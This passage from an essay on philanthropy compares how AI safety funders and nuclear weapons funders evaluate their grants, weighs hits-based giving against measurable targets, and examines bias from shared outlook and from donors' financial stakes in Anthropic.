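The goal of AI safety is presumably for people to develop extremely capable AI without a catastrophe. Grants have paid for trained researchers, new institutes, ways of testing models and part of the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. MacArthur's evaluators would probably have called most of these gains palliative or stabilising, not transformative. It is hard to see how they would lead to reliable control of systems that outperform people at everything, especially if those systems arrive as soon as Coefficient Giving fears. AI grantees also depend on other people's decisions, as nuclear grantees did. A company can release a model even after grantees have shown it that the model is dangerous.

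None of the large AI safety funders seems to have published an outside evaluation on the scale of MacArthur's. Coefficient Giving's view that its early AI grants have proved worthwhile is a self-assessment. Nuclear philanthropy may therefore look less effective than AI safety philanthropy partly because its disappointments are better documented.

AI funders could reply that MacArthur's test suits a programme with a deadline and a measurable target, but is wrong for hits-based giving. Nuclear funders could make the same argument, citing the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program as a hit. A donor who requires nuclear grantees to show a clear path to success, but AI researchers to show only a chance of a breakthrough, applies a double standard.

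Open Philanthropy came close to doing this in 2015 and 2016. It defended its choice by arguing that AI's worst case was worse. That argument can justify accepting longer odds, but a funder that relies on it should say how much longer, and Open Philanthropy didn't.

### Novelty, shared outlook and financial interest

Novelty is the least likely source of bias, since AI risk received almost no money when the idea was new. A shared outlook is a more likely source. Donors who care about future generations rightly give extra weight to extinction, and that concern is not a bias. But people who share an outlook also rely on one another to answer factual questions, such as which forecasters to trust or whether anyone would survive a nuclear winter, and this can introduce bias. Open Philanthropy also investigated AI far more thoroughly than nuclear weapons. Grilo belongs to the same movement as these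 donors, and his preference for AI became uncertain when he changed one measure. If the ranking depends that much on one measure, donors should have examined it more often than they have.

The nuclear donors have an outlook of their own. If Ruhl's count is right, they have neglected the question of how to contain a nuclear war, partly because they find the subject distasteful. This neglect probably hasn't reduced the field's total budget much, but an impartial donor would object to letting distaste influence what gets funded.

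Financial interest probably affects which AI projects get money more than it affects the choice between AI and nuclear weapons. The main donors chose AI before they owned shares in Anthropic. The temptation is stronger within AI safety, because a grant to investigate Anthropic could lower the value of a donor's shares, while a grant for research that Anthropic can use could raise it. Outsiders could look for this bias if funders published the proposals they rejected, with the applicants' permission, and explained why they rejected them.
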